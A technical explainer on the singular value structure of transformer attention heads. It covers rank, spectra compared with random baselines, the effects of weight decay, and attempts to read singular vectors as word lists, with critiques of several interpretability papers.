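With normalisation, the score is no longer bilinear, so the score for a sum of features isn't the sum of their separate scores. Suppose the query and key are both (1, 0), which gives a score of 1. Adding an unrelated feature (0, 3) to the key would leave an ordinary dot product unchanged, but it lowers the normalised score to 1/√10, or about 0.32.

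Query-key normalisation comes after W_Q and W_K, so the attention score depends on W_Q^T W_Q and W_K^T W_K as well as W_QK. Doubling W_Q doubles every singular value of W_QK without changing any attention score, so a large singular value no longer implies a strong effect. We can still measure the query and key lengths on a particular text and treat them as constants. Ordinary layer normalisation doesn't cause this problem if we take the normalised vector as the head's input, because it comes before W_Q and W_K.

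### Heads that share keys and values

Models store the keys and values of earlier tokens while generating text, which takes a lot of memory. Grouped-query attention reduces the memory needed by giving several query heads the same W_K and W_V. Llama 3, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 use it. In Llama 3 8B, each layer has 32 query heads but 8 key matrices and 8 value matrices, so four query heads share each key matrix and value matrix.

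The four heads in a group have different W_QK matrices, but all four read the same 128-dimensional subspace on the key side. Their W_OV matrices also share a single input subspace. This overlap comes from the shared key and value weights, so it isn't evidence that two heads have learned related functions, even though two random subspaces of this size in a 4,096-dimensional stream would overlap by only about 3%. If an earlier head writes nothing into the shared key subspace, none of the four heads can use its output through key composition.

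We can stack the four distance-zero query-key matrices vertically and take one SVD. The stack still has rank at most 128, and its SVD gives a single set of key-side directions for the whole group. Separate SVDs would give each head its own directions within the same subspace.

The free changes of basis also have to match within a group. *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) proves this for rotations of queries and keys, and *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) makes the same point about rescaling. In *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026), every head also uses the same rotary matrices, so a group still has one free rotation and scale per plane. For Llama 3 8B, this gives 1,024 free numbers per layer on the query-key side, compared with 524,288 if there were separate keys for each query head and no rotary encoding.

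### Latent attention adds a factor

Multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced and Kimi K2 also uses, saves memory by storing one compressed vector per token. A shared matrix W_D compresses x_n, and each head has its own matrices W_UK and W_UV to produce keys and values from the result. Leaving out position and the normalisation of the compressed vector,

W_QK = W_Q^T W_UK W_D and W_OV = W_O W_UV W_D

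DeepSeek also compresses queries, so W_Q is itself a product of two matrices. In DeepSeek-V3, W_D maps 7,168 dimensions to 512. All 128 heads receive their values through the same 512 dimensions, whereas separate value matrices could together cover all 7,168. The compression therefore limits the layer as a whole, but it doesn't lower the maximum rank of a single head, which is already only 128.

A rotation between W_Q and W_UK would make the compressed vectors less efficient to use, so DeepSeek handles position separately. Each head adds a second score, using a rotated query and a rotated key that all heads share:

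score(m, n) = x_m^T W_Q^T W_UK W_D x_n + x_m^T W_QR^T R_(n-m) W_KR x_n

This helps with interpretation because the first term has one matrix for all distances, so we can take its SVD without choosing r. The second term can still respond to content, so analysing only the first may miss part of what a head matches.

*A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Learning Dynamics* (Jha and Reagen, 2025) studied how latent attention affects the spectrum during training. Jha and Reagen trained 12-layer Llama-style models with 130 million parameters on 2.2 billion tokens. One model used standard attention, one applied rotary encoding before expanding the compressed vectors, and one used decoupled position scores like DeepSeek's. They compared each layer's spectrum with the Marchenko-Pastur law, which gives the range of squared singular values expected from a random matrix, and counted values above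 that range as outliers. They also measured stable rank, the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest one.

| Measure | Standard | Latent, early rotation | Latent, decoupled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outliers per layer | 60 to 65 | 60 to 65 | 0 |
| Share of spectrum in outliers | nearly 70% | nearly 70% | under 30% |
| Stable rank | about 12 | about 45 | about 5 |
| Perplexity | 26.89 | 27.72 | 26.86 |

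Jha and Reagen conclude that sharing the rotary part across heads prevents the model from concentrating its capacity in a few directions. I don't think the spectra support this. They report a layer that has no outliers but a sizeable share of its spectrum in outliers, which is impossible. They also say that the compressed input has 32 dimensions, which would limit the rank to 32, but they report 60 outliers and a stable rank of 45. They report that the decoupled model keeps over 60% of its normalised stable rank, although its raw stable rank is the lowest of the three models.

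The choice of matrix is also a problem. The paper stacks all the heads and analyses W_Q W_K^T, which compares one head's queries with another head's keys, although the model never does this. Rescaling queries and keys by inverse factors can change this matrix's singular values without changing the model's function. The Marchenko-Pastur law also applies to a single random matrix, not a product of two, so even untrained weights can give singular values outside its range. For the decoupled model, the paper analyses only the rotary part, which has half as many rows.

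The decoupled model predicted text as well as the standard one. It did only slightly worse when a quarter or three quarters of each head's dimensions encoded position, instead of half. Removing rotary encoding from latent attention raised perplexity to 31.54.

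## How much of its available rank does a head use?

In GPT-2 small, W_QK and W_OV can each have rank 64 at most. A trained head might still do most of its work with far fewer directions, and researchers often describe attention as low-rank. They use the phrase for three different claims, and none of them implies the others:

- The architecture limits W_QK and W_OV to rank d_head, whatever happens in training.
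- Within that limit, a few singular values are much larger than the rest.
- On real text, the attention pattern or the layer's output varies mainly along a few directions.

The architectural limit also applies to the rank of the table of scores on a text of n tokens, so once n exceeds 64, there are tables that no choice of weights can produce. *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* (Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald, 2024) credits Bhojanapalli and colleagues with showing in 2020 that this low-rank bottleneck limits what attention can express.

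The head dimension limits the rank of the attention scores but not of the attention pattern, because applying softmax to the scores can raise the rank. In a GPT-style model, each token puts positive weight on itself and none on later tokens, so the pattern is a triangular matrix with a positive diagonal and has full rank. Such a pattern can be low-rank only approximately, meaning that most of its singular values are small.

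Most theorems about how much rank a head uses concern untrained networks. *Mind the Gap* (2024) describes two kinds of "rank collapse". In the first, repeated matrix multiplication makes all the tokens' vectors converge as depth grows. In the second, the gap between the attention pattern's largest singular value and the others widens as the text gets longer, so the head does little more than average its inputs. Hayase, Collins and Karakida, in *Gaussian Equivalence for Self-Attention*, object that this analysis treats the entries of the pattern as independent, which they aren't. Neither result establishes how many directions a trained head uses.

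### Counting the singular values that matter

An effective rank counts large singular values fully and small ones only partly. One common version is the participation ratio:

participation ratio = (Σ σ_k²)² / Σ σ_k⁴

Two matrices of rank 64 can have very different values of (Σσᵢ²)² / Σσᵢ⁴, where the σᵢ are the singular values. If all 64 nonzero singular values equal s, the ratio is (64s²)² / 64s⁴ = 64. If one is 10 and the other 63 are 1, it is (100 + 63)² / (10,000 + 63), or about 2.6.

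Other definitions give very different answers for the second matrix:

| Measure | 64 equal values | One 10 and 63 ones |
|---|---|---|
| Participation ratio | 64 | 2.6 |
| Sum of squares over largest square | 64 | 1.6 |
| Exponential of the entropy of σ_k / Σσ | 64 | 53 |
| Number of values needed for 95% of Σσ | 61 | 61 |

The participation ratio squares the singular values first, so the 10 counts for more than all the 1s combined. The 95% count doesn't square them and gives the same result for both matrices. Papers use all four measures, often under similar names, so comparing figures across papers is risky.

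### What random weights look like

Before calling a spectrum concentrated, we need to know what it looked like before training. Take an m by n matrix with m ≤ n, whose entries are independent random numbers with mean zero and standard deviation s. The Marchenko-Pastur law says that as the matrix grows, its singular values fill the range from ν₋ = s(√n - √m) to ν₊ = s(√n + √m), with density

P(ν) = √((ν₊² - ν²)(ν² - ν₋²)) / (π m s² ν)

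Before training, the singular values of one head's W_Q in GPT-2 small, a 64 by 768 matrix, range from 19.7s to 35.7s, where s is the standard deviation of the entries. The smallest is therefore more than half the largest. For a square matrix, the range starts at zero and many singular values are small even before training.

W_QK is a product of two such matrices, which makes its singular values more unequal than those of either factor. With random weights, its participation ratio is about 64 / (1 + 2 × 64/768), or 55. A trained head with a participation ratio of 55 therefore has a spectrum no more concentrated than an untrained head's.

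The blog post *Singular Value Structure of Transformer Attention Heads* makes this comparison head by head. Most heads in GPT-2 are close to the random baseline, and the strongest outliers are in early layers. Larger models have lower ratios, most clearly in the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The post is a work in progress and has at least one slip, a reference to layer 18 of a 12-layer model, so its figures are provisional.

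A head close to the baseline can still have sharp attention. Suppose W_QK is 10 times the identity on some 64-dimensional subspace. The spectrum is flat and the participation ratio is 64, but tokens can attend very sharply to others like themselves. Training can also change every singular vector without changing any singular value.

### Where trained weights depart from randomness

*Small Singular Values Matter* (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2024) used the Marchenko-Pastur law to test for learning in BERT, Pythia-410M and Llama 3.1 8B. The analysis covered each layer's query, key, value and output matrices, with all heads stacked together. The query, key and value matrices had singular values well above the range expected for a random matrix, while those of the output matrices mostly stayed within it.

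To check that the outliers reflect something learned, the study compared each matrix's reading directions with the eigenvectors of the covariance of its real inputs, which are directions along which the inputs vary without correlation. The overlap for each reading direction was its largest dot product with any eigenvector. In 768 dimensions, a random direction would give roughly 0.1. Directions with outlying singular values had much higher overlaps, above 0.5 in one of BERT's feed-forward matrices, while those with singular values inside the random range showed little overlap.

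In Llama, the key and value matrices are 1,024 by 4,096 because heads share them, so the range expected of a random matrix has a lower edge above zero. In two of the blocks tested, a few singular values fell below that edge, and their directions also overlapped with the inputs. A small singular value can therefore be learned, if training has weakened a direction that would otherwise pass through the matrix.

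Staats and colleagues then sorted the singular values of every matrix of one type in Pythia into tenths by size, set one tenth to zero, and measured the rise in perplexity.

| Matrices | Effect of removing a tenth of the singular values |
|---|---|
| Query, key, value | largest tenth matters most, and the effect shrinks steadily down the spectrum |
| Attention output | only a few of the largest values matter much |
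| Feed-forward | largest tenth matters most, but the smallest tenth matters more than some in the middle |

So the title's claim is mainly about feed-forward layers. For queries, keys and values, the smaller singular values carry some information, but a singular value's size is a reasonable guide to its importance.

Small singular values mattered more after fine-tuning, which is further training on a specific task. When Staats and colleagues removed the smallest tenth of BERT's singular values and then fine-tuned it to answer yes-or-no questions, its accuracy stayed within the variation between runs. When they fine-tuned first and then removed the smallest tenth, accuracy fell sharply. They conclude that fine-tuning works mainly through these directions. But fine-tuning after a removal also lets the rest of the network compensate, so removing any useful part of the spectrum would reduce accuracy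 less before fine-tuning than after. Comparing the tenths after fine-tuning gives better evidence. The final version of *Small Singular Values Matter* reports that the smallest tenth can rank third in influence. This experiment cut all matrices except the embeddings at once, so it doesn't show that attention was responsible.

These results also don't carry over directly to single heads, because the separate spectra of W_Q and W_K depend on the head's internal coordinates, which are arbitrary and don't affect the spectrum of W_QK.

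### Directions that real inputs use

Since softmax cancels whatever a component adds equally to every source token's score, Sanyal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SVD-Attention*, score each component of W_QK using both the weights and a sample of inputs:

importance = σ_k √(variance of u_k · x across tokens × variance of v_k · x across tokens)

One study kept the highest-scoring components until they accounted for a chosen share of the total, and deleted the rest without retraining. It tested this on the last four layers of RoBERTa-base, a 12-layer encoder. The original model scored 83.01 out of 100 on question answering.

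| Share of importance kept | Components kept per head, of 64 | Needed if all were equally important | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 49 | 58 | 83.24 |
| 80% | 38 | 52 | 83.09 |
| 70% | 29 | 45 | 82.85 |

These heads can lose more than half their components with almost no effect. But importance is only moderately concentrated, since a head whose components all mattered equally would need just 45 of them to reach 70% of the total.

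The result doesn't extend to the whole model. Keeping 70% of the importance in layers 4 to 7 instead lowered the score to 52.23. Sanyal and colleagues say their diagnostic predicts which layers can be cut, but the layers they highlight seem to be those where cutting turned out to do little harm. In an image classifier, they highlight layers 6 to 8, although the method removed more from layers 0 to 2 at the same threshold.

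The importance score may contribute to such failures because it is zero when all queries have the same component along u_k, even if the keys differ along v_k. Suppose every query has component 1 along u_k, and two source tokens have components 0 and 5 along v_k. Then this part of W_QK raises the second token's attention score by 5σ_k for every query. A head that always attends to the same kind of token could rely on such a part of W_QK, and the method would delete it.

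Ranking components using data as well as singular values works better than using singular values alone. In layers 4 to 7 of RoBERTa, on a second question-answering dataset, the original score was 70.81. Ranking by singular value reduced it to 20.73. The combined ranking reduced it only to 59.77, with about ten fewer components kept per head. The best low-rank approximation to the weights can therefore preserve the model's behaviour poorly.

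For Llama 2, the count is harder to interpret. The method decomposes the distance-zero matrix and writes the queries and keys in its singular coordinates before applying the rotary rotation. With rotary encoding, only some changes of basis leave the scores at every distance the same, and this generally isn't one of them. Scores at other distances can therefore change even when every component is kept.

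### Why training lowers rank

Part of the explanation is that training changes a matrix more in some directions than in others. *Low Rank Gradients and Where to Find Them* (Sonthalia et al., 2025) shows that the gradient for a network's input weights is approximately low-rank, with two dominant rank-one terms. Repeated updates of this kind strengthen a few directions until their singular values exceed the range produced by random initialization.

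Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, much like adding a penalty of (λ/2)(‖W_Q‖² + ‖W_K‖²) to the loss, where λ sets the penalty's strength. Because attention multiplies W_Q and W_K together, penalising their size also favours a low-rank product.

To see why, consider a single component σ u v^T. We can build it from a column a u and a row b v^T with ab = σ. The penalty (a² + b²)/2 is smallest when a = b = √σ, and it then equals σ. For the whole matrix,

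Σ σ_k ≤ ‖W_Q‖ ‖W_K‖ ≤ (‖W_Q‖² + ‖W_K‖²)/2

and the best choice of factors achieves equality. The sum of the singular values is called the nuclear norm. Penalising the squared entries of W_QK directly would cost σ²/2 per component, and the pull towards zero would fade as σ shrank. The nuclear norm pulls equally hard at every size, so it can push a weak component all the way to zero.

Kobayashi and colleagues solve a simple case in which a linear network fits a target matrix. Let the target's singular values be 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and let λ be 0.5:

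| Penalty applied to | Singular values after training |
|---|---|
| two factors | 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0, 0 |
| one matrix | 0.67, 0.53, 0.40, 0.27, 0.13 |

Both penalties shrink the matrix, but only the penalty on two factors lowers its rank.

They also prove that this pressure starts long before training converges. Let D = W_Q W_Q^T - W_K W_K^T, which is zero when the factors are balanced. If the loss depends only on W_Q^T W_K, its gradient changes both terms of D by the same amount, so only weight decay changes D. In continuous time, D shrinks as e^(-2λt). Once D is zero, the penalty is exactly λ times the nuclear norm of W_Q^T W_K. When the factors are balanced, the singular values of a head's W_Q are also the square roots of those of its W_QK, so the separate spectra of W_Q and W_K are less arbitrary than the algebra alone would allow.

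In Llama 2 7B, the factors are close to balanced, which shows that the conditions for the nuclear-norm penalty are met but does not show that the matrices have low rank. Kobayashi and colleagues tested the effect on rank directly by training 125-million-parameter models on 10 billion tokens with different amounts of weight decay on attention. More decay lowered the rank of both W_QK and W_OV but had little effect on prediction. With feed-forward decay fixed at 0.25, perplexity was 11.63 with no attention decay, 11.52 with attention decay of 0.1 and 11.58 with 0.25.

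*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) found a weaker effect in a larger test, using OLMo-2 models with a billion parameters. At the usual weight decay of 0.1, W_QK and W_OV both stayed close to full rank. Raising weight decay to 1.0 roughly halved the rank of W_QK but barely changed that of W_OV. In Llama-2 models, the rank of W_OV held steady up to 1.0. Beyond that, both the rank and the models' performance collapsed.

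This pattern fits the theory poorly. Rotary encoding makes the loss depend on more than W_Q^T W_K, and OLMo-2 also normalises its queries and keys, so the proof doesn't strictly cover W_QK in these models. Neither complication applies to W_OV, yet its rank changed less. Training may push both matrices towards low rank, but lowering the rank of W_OV may raise prediction error more.

Both studies use the 95% count, which gives 61 whether a spectrum of 64 values is flat or has a single dominant value. The "near full rank" that Han and colleagues report is therefore compatible with a low participation ratio.

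### The dimension of attention outputs

What a layer writes on real text depends on its inputs and attention patterns as well as its weights. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, collected 10 million output vectors at each point they studied, subtracted the mean, and computed the entropy-based effective rank. In the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the attention output had an effective rank of about 2,520 out of 4,096, or 62%. These are their results for middle layers of other models, as a share of d_model:

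| Model | Text | Attention output | Feed-forward output | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | English | 67% | 92% | 85% |
| Pythia-160M | English | 57% | 77% | 86% |
| Pythia-2.8B | English | 65% | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3-4B | English | 44% | 58% | 39% |
| Qwen3-8B | Chinese | 58% | 87% | 77% |
| Qwen3-8B | code | 59% | 85% | 49% |

Attention outputs have a lower effective rank than feed-forward outputs in every row. The paper's summary puts the residual stream's effective rank at around 90%, but in two of the Qwen3 rows the residual stream has a lower effective rank than the attention output. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) counted features rather than dimensions in Pythia-70M and also found the fewest in attention outputs.

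These figures describe all the heads in a layer together. One head in Llama 3.1 8B can write to at most 128 dimensions, so a layer's 32 heads could fill all 4,096 if their subspaces didn't overlap. The low total could come from heads that each use their full rank but write to some of the same directions. Wang, Ge and colleagues favour this explanation. They find that the strongest output directions follow the variation in the heads' averaged values, while the output matrix causes most of the drop among the weakest directions.

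This is compatible with the finding by Staats and colleagues that output matrices look almost random, because a random square matrix already has many small singular values. If its inputs varied equally in all directions, its outputs would have an entropy-based effective rank of about 80% of the maximum. The last matrix in a feed-forward layer usually has several times more columns than rows, and a random matrix of that shape would give more than 95%. Some of the gap between attention and feed-forward outputs may therefore come from the shapes of their matrices rather than from training.

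The gap matters for sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite a model's internal vectors as sums of a few learned directions. When the vectors occupy only part of the space, many of these directions go unused. In an autoencoder with a million directions for the outputs of one attention layer of Llama 3.1 8B, 87% of the directions never became active. Wang, Ge and colleagues cut this to below 1% by starting the directions inside the subspace that the outputs mainly occupy and changing the optimiser.

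## Do a head's singular vectors have a readable meaning?

A singular value measures how strong a component is, but not what it responds to or writes. The simplest way to find out is to turn the component's singular vectors into lists of words. In the later layers of GPT-2, many of these lists have an obvious theme, such as places or newspapers. It is harder to show that singular vectors are the right directions to read, or that the model uses them as the lists suggest.

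### From a vector to a list of words

Beren Millidge and Sid Black proposed the method in 2022. For a single head, it works as follows:

1. Take the SVD of W_OV, which gives W_OV = Σ_k σ_k u_k v_k^T.
2. Pick a writing direction u_k. It has one entry per dimension of the residual stream.
3. Multiply it by the unembedding. The result, W_U u_k, has one entry per vocabulary token.
4. Read off the tokens with the largest entries, then do the same for -u_k.

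If the head attends fully to a token with vector x, component k adds σ_k (v_k · x) W_U u_k to the logits, ignoring the final normalisation and anything later layers do with the output. So the list shows which tokens the component can promote, but not which inputs make v_k · x large.

Papers that use row vectors call the writing directions "right" singular vectors, which makes it easy to interpret the wrong set. Campregher and colleagues used the method on heads in GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B, and their printed formula unembeds the reading directions, though this may only be a notation error.

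### Themes in late layers

Millidge and Black mostly studied GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers of 16 heads. These are some of the themes they found in layer 22:

| Head | Themes of individual singular vectors |
|---|---|
| 22.10 | writing; recordings; newspapers and reading; Twitter and other social media |
| 22.15 | playing; musicians, theatre and film; organisations and teams |
| 22.8 | mostly places, but one about computer operating systems |
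| 22.3 | cold; rain; killing and the undead; dogs and other animals |
| 22.2 | some punctuation patterns, others with no clear theme |

The first singular vector usually has no theme and promotes either the most common tokens or the rarest. In many heads, the remaining vectors each cover part of one broad subject. Head 22.3 is an exception, with several clear but unrelated themes.

Readability falls steadily towards the start of the model, and by about layer 5 most of the vectors are unreadable. Molina (2023), in *Traveling Words*, found the same trend in GPT-2 small by interpreting both the input and output sides of each component. Of the 12 heads in each layer, none was interpretable in layer 0, one in layer 5 and nine in layer 11. In head 11.3, which deals with jobs and industries, one component reads "Dairy" and writes "USDA" (the US agriculture department), and another reads "trading"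 and writes "Sales".

Early heads may still write something meaningful despite this trend. The unembedding converts the residual stream to token logits at the end of the model, while early heads' output is used largely by later layers, which may read other directions.

Identifying a head's theme also doesn't show what the head does with that theme. Molina describes head 11.10 as dealing with first and last names, but the head is one of the negative name movers in the IOI circuit, so it lowers the logits of names it attends to. To see this from a component, we would have to check whether the component reads and writes names with opposite signs.

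### How many vectors are readable?

Millidge and Black estimate that 70% to 80% of the top 50 singular vectors in later layers are highly interpretable. But their systematic counts cover feed-forward weights, not attention heads. They spent about six hours labelling by hand the first 40 singular vectors of each feed-forward input matrix in GPT-2 medium, 960 in all. They counted a vector as interpretable if roughly 70% to 80% of its top tokens fitted one theme. They estimated that labelling 50 vectors in every attention head would have taken about 100 hours.

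They also had GPT-3 label the first 30 vectors of the feed-forward matrices in three sizes of GPT-2. They prompted it to say what a list of words had in common, then to judge whether that answer was right. The share of vectors that passed both checks rose from 40% or 50% in early layers to 80% or 90% in late ones. GPT-3 tended to invent themes for meaningless lists, and Millidge and Black only partly corrected for this. When they read the vectors by hand, the first was usually unreadable and readability declined among the later ones, but GPT-3's labels showed no such pattern.

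So for attention heads, the 70% to 80% figure is an impression from browsing. Millidge and Black thought that the vectors of heads became harder to read after about the first 30, and they had much less success with W_QK. (The feed-forward side has since developed separately: *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* treats each component of those weights as a detector paired with an effect.)

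Even a readable list of top tokens describes only part of a singular vector. When Millidge and Black turned a vector's top tokens back into a direction, that direction had a cosine of only about 0.5 with the original vector, so it accounted for about a quarter of the vector's squared length.

### Nearly equal singular values

A reader of Millidge and Black's work objected that singular vectors aren't unique when components have equal strengths, so the word lists may not be either. Suppose a head reads direction a and writes "fire" along f, and reads b and writes "music" along m, each with strength 10. All four are unit vectors, with a perpendicular to b and f perpendicular to m. Then

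10 f a^T + 10 m b^T = 5 (f + m)(a + b)^T + 5 (f - m)(a - b)^T

Both sides are valid SVDs of the same matrix. The first gives one list about fire and one about music. The second gives one list that mixes the two and another that contrasts fire with music. Nothing in the weights determines which SVD we get, so the vectors depend on the software.

Strengths that are close but not equal cause a milder version of this problem. If the two strengths are 10.1 and 9.9, and a small change to the weights makes each input also write 0.1 along the other's output, the singular vectors turn by 22.5 degrees. With strengths of 12 and 8, the same change turns them by only 1.4 degrees.

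The objection seemed serious because Millidge and Black had plotted a spectrum in which nearly all the singular values looked like either 10 or 0. They replied that the plot was misleading because it included the values beyond the 64th, which are zero, and on a logarithmic scale the drop to zero flattened everything before it. In a corrected plot of the first 64, the values declined roughly exponentially to about 0.6, and none was especially close to its neighbours.

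This rules out the extreme case, but neighbouring singular vectors may still be partly mixed. If the singular values fall steadily from about 10 to 0.6, each is about 4% smaller than the last. A change like the one in the example, about 2% of a component's strength, would then rotate two neighbouring vectors by 22.5 degrees. Components with very different singular values would stay distinct.

### Two signs, and themes that aren't there

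Because u and v can change sign together, each component has two lists of tokens. An input with a positive dot product with v promotes one list and suppresses the other, and a negative dot product reverses the effect. In head 22.3, Millidge and Black found a component with tokens related to fire in one list and ice in the other.

Having two lists also gives a reader two chances to find a theme. If 30% of meaningless lists looked meaningful by chance, 51% of meaningless components would have at least one such list. Molina keeps whichever sign puts the writing direction closest to some token's embedding, which is convenient but probably favours readable lists. Measuring v · x on real text would be better, because it would show which sign occurs.

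People are good at finding themes in word lists, so the results need controls. Millidge and Black applied their method to random Gaussian matrices and found no themes. This shows that the unembedding doesn't create themes by itself, but not that singular vectors are special. If a head's outputs all relate to literature and the press, almost any direction in its output space might produce a list on those topics. The right control is to mix the singular vectors with random directions from the same head's 64-dimensional output space and have someone label them without knowing which are which.

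Head 22.3 is some evidence that singular vectors would be more readable than random mixtures of them. Its singular vectors separate the cold, animal and undead components, which a random mixture should muddle together in one list. But this is only one head, and it was picked as an example, so it can't settle the question.

### Deleting a component

If a component's label is right, it should help us predict the effect of deleting that component, which means replacing W_OV with W_OV - σ_k u_k v_k^T. Millidge and Black gave GPT-2 medium a prompt that made "fire" a very likely next word. Deleting the fire component of head 22.3 lowered the log-probability of "fire" much more than deleting the head's other components did, while deleting an ice component raised it.

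The head is in the second-to-last layer, so its output goes almost directly to the unembedding. Deleting the fire component when it is active therefore has to lower the logit of "fire", and the test mainly shows that the component was active when expected. Millidge and Black also found that deleting one component rarely changed the model's overall behavior, because many parts of the network contribute to the same prediction.

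### Learning which components a task needs

Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, start from a task instead of a word list and search for the components that GPT-2 small needs to perform it. They first fold the biases into each matrix. For W_OV, this adds a column:

[W_O b_V + b_O/12, W_O W_V]

Here b_O is the output bias of the whole layer, which they divide equally among its 12 heads. The extra column raises the maximum rank from 64 to 65. They also expand W_QK, but they don't set the key bias to zero first, so that bias affects the SVD. They treat the feed-forward weights similarly.

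Every component k then gets a mask m_k between 0 and 1. In the output-value and feed-forward matrices, the component's output becomes

σ_k u_k v_k^T (m_k x + (1 - m_k) x')

where x is the normal input and x' is the input from an altered sentence with a different answer. A component with a mask of 0 still writes something realistic, but it carries no information about the right answer. In W_QK, the mask simply scales the component down, because two sets of scores would interfere within one softmax.

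The model's weights stay fixed, and training adjusts only the masks to minimise

KL(original predictions, masked predictions) + λ Σ_k m_k

The KL divergence measures how far the masked model's output probabilities are from the original ones, and is zero if they are identical. The second term pushes masks towards zero. Ahmad and colleagues count a component as removed if its mask ends up at 0.01 or below.

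They tested this on the IOI task and two others. In the greater-than task, the model completes "The treaty lasted from the year 1314 to the year 13" with a two-digit number above 14. In the pronoun task, it continues "So David is a really great friend, isn't" with "he".

| Task | Components removed | KL divergence | Accuracy, masked and full | Same answer as full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 91.3% | 0.21 | 70%, 79% | 77% |
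| Greater-than | 95.2% | 0.23 | not reported | 33% |
| Pronouns | 96.8% | 0.13 | 75%, 77% | 86% |

The pronoun result is good. The greater-than result is poor if the last column means what it appears to, although that task has several correct answers and the masked model may have produced another valid one. The ranks of the matrices add up to about 37,000 components, so the "sparse" IOI mask still keeps around 3,200 of them.

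Ahmad and colleagues report that the learned masks gave a much lower KL divergence than keeping the largest components or a random SVD baseline, but their appendix doesn't include the figures. A more telling test would randomly rotate each head's components within the same subspace and then learn masks for the rotated directions. If the new masks worked as well with as few directions, the singular vectors would be no more special than other directions in that subspace.

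### Several functions in one head

Ahmad and colleagues then looked more closely at W_QK in head 9.6, one of the name movers. They describe three components that the IOI mask kept:

| Component | Mask | Gives high scores to | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | the first token of the text | start of sequence |
| 7 | 0.64 | names (3.5 on average), not verbs (-4.4) | people versus actions |
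| 28 | 0.97 | names, especially at first mention | importance of a person |

The 28th component has the strongest mask, which is more evidence that a large singular value doesn't make a component important for a given task.

The head adds the components' scores before applying softmax, so the components aren't independent computations. Component 7 scores names about 8 points higher than verbs on average. The model divides scores by 8, so this component alone gives a name about 2.7 times as much attention as a verb.

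Some of the interpretations are weakly supported. Component 28 gives "Kevin" a score of 5.22 at first mention and 2.07 at the second, but it gives "and" between 2.92 and 3.85, which doesn't fit a detector of important people. In head 10.0, another name mover, Ahmad and colleagues suggest that component 20 favours the correct name. It does so in 54% to 59% of cases, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

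The greater-than task shows a different problem, which is that a component with a low mask may still have a function. In head 9.1, component 31 gives its highest score to the last two digits of the starting year in 100% of prompts, and component 26 does so in 91%. Yet component 31 has a mask of 1, while component 26 has a mask of almost 0. If components are redundant, the penalty on masks may keep some and drop others that do the same thing.

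### Pronouns and readable lists

For pronouns, Ahmad and colleagues returned to unembedding the writing directions of W_OV, and compared each list with how active the component was on real prompts:

| Component | Top tokens | Mask | Mean activity, "he" prompts | Mean activity, "she" prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.7, second | his, he, himself | 1.00 | 0.12 | -0.45 |
| 10.9, first | her, she, herself | 1.00 | -0.27 | 0.65 |
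| 11.7, first | herself, her, hers | 0.00 | 0.76 | 0.77 |

The component in head 11.7 has a clearly feminine list of tokens and the largest singular value of the three, 22. But it is equally active for both kinds of prompt, so it can't help the model tell them apart. The list of tokens alone would have made it look like the best candidate.

The component in head 9.7 responds more strongly to "she" prompts than to "he" prompts, but the response is negative. Its main effect is to suppress masculine words when the subject is a woman.

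To test for a causal role, Ahmad and colleagues replaced the activity of the gender components with its average on prompts of the other gender. They added the resulting change, sometimes multiplied by a scale factor, to the residual stream just before the unembedding. The gap below is the correct pronoun's logit minus the other pronoun's logit.

| Scale | Gap, "he" prompts | Switched to "she" | Gap, "she" prompts | Switched to "he" |
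|---|---|---|---|---|
| no change | 2.53 | | 2.84 | |
| 1 | -1.10 | 83.5% | 1.01 | 4.7% |
| 2 | -3.82 | 100% | -1.73 | 67.0% |
| 5 | -11.80 | 100% | -9.87 | 100% |

They conclude that these components control the pronoun, citing nearly complete reversals. But the reversals in both directions require a scale of 5. A large enough push along a direction that the unembedding maps to "he" will produce "he" whether or not the model normally relies on that direction. The first swap, at scale 1, is better evidence of ordinary behaviour. At that scale, the components account for much of the preference for "he", but most "she" predictions do not change.

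Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal justification for treating singular directions as meaningful units. Franco and colleagues later tried to justify this with a theory of why singular vectors match features. All of the experiments used GPT-2 small.

### Labelling every head automatically

Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, describe a head as a channel with gates. For one token to influence another through a component of W_QK, the receiving token must match the component's query direction and the source token its key direction. The source must also match a reading direction of W_OV. If the head attends fully to a source with vector x, the length of what it writes is

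√(Σ_j σ_j² (v_j · x)²)

because the writing directions are perpendicular unit vectors. Cho and colleagues leave out the rotary rotation, so for Llama models their W_QK is the distance-zero matrix.

They label singular vectors by the text that activates them instead of by unembedding them. This is better suited to early layers and to the directions a head reads from, where the unembedding may not apply. For all 512 heads of Llama 3.2-1B, they took the top three components of W_QK and W_OV, with both sides and both signs of each, for a total of 12,288 directions. They ran 5 million tokens of text through the model and gave a language model the 16 examples that activated each direction most. The language model wrote a label for each direction, which they scored by how well it distinguished 8 activating examples from 20 others.

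A perfect label has a score (F1) of 1, and random guessing gets 0.143. Many directions scored near 1, but many others scored zero, perhaps because their function is too abstract to describe by the words in the text. These labels belong to head 25 of layer 11:

| Direction | Label, shortened | Score |
|---|---|---|
| query, component 1 | "from" followed by a place | 0.85 |
| key, component 1 | "Inc", file extensions, abbreviations such as NY | 0.67 |
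| query, component 2 | religious and cultural festivals | 0.96 |
| key, component 2 | months, holidays and seasonal events | 1.00 |
| value, component 2, reversed | pumpkin spice and Halloween | 0.96 |

It makes sense to label the two signs of a singular vector separately, but the query and key labels still have to be read as a pair. The second component raises the score when both tokens match the labels above, and also when both point in directions opposite to their labels.

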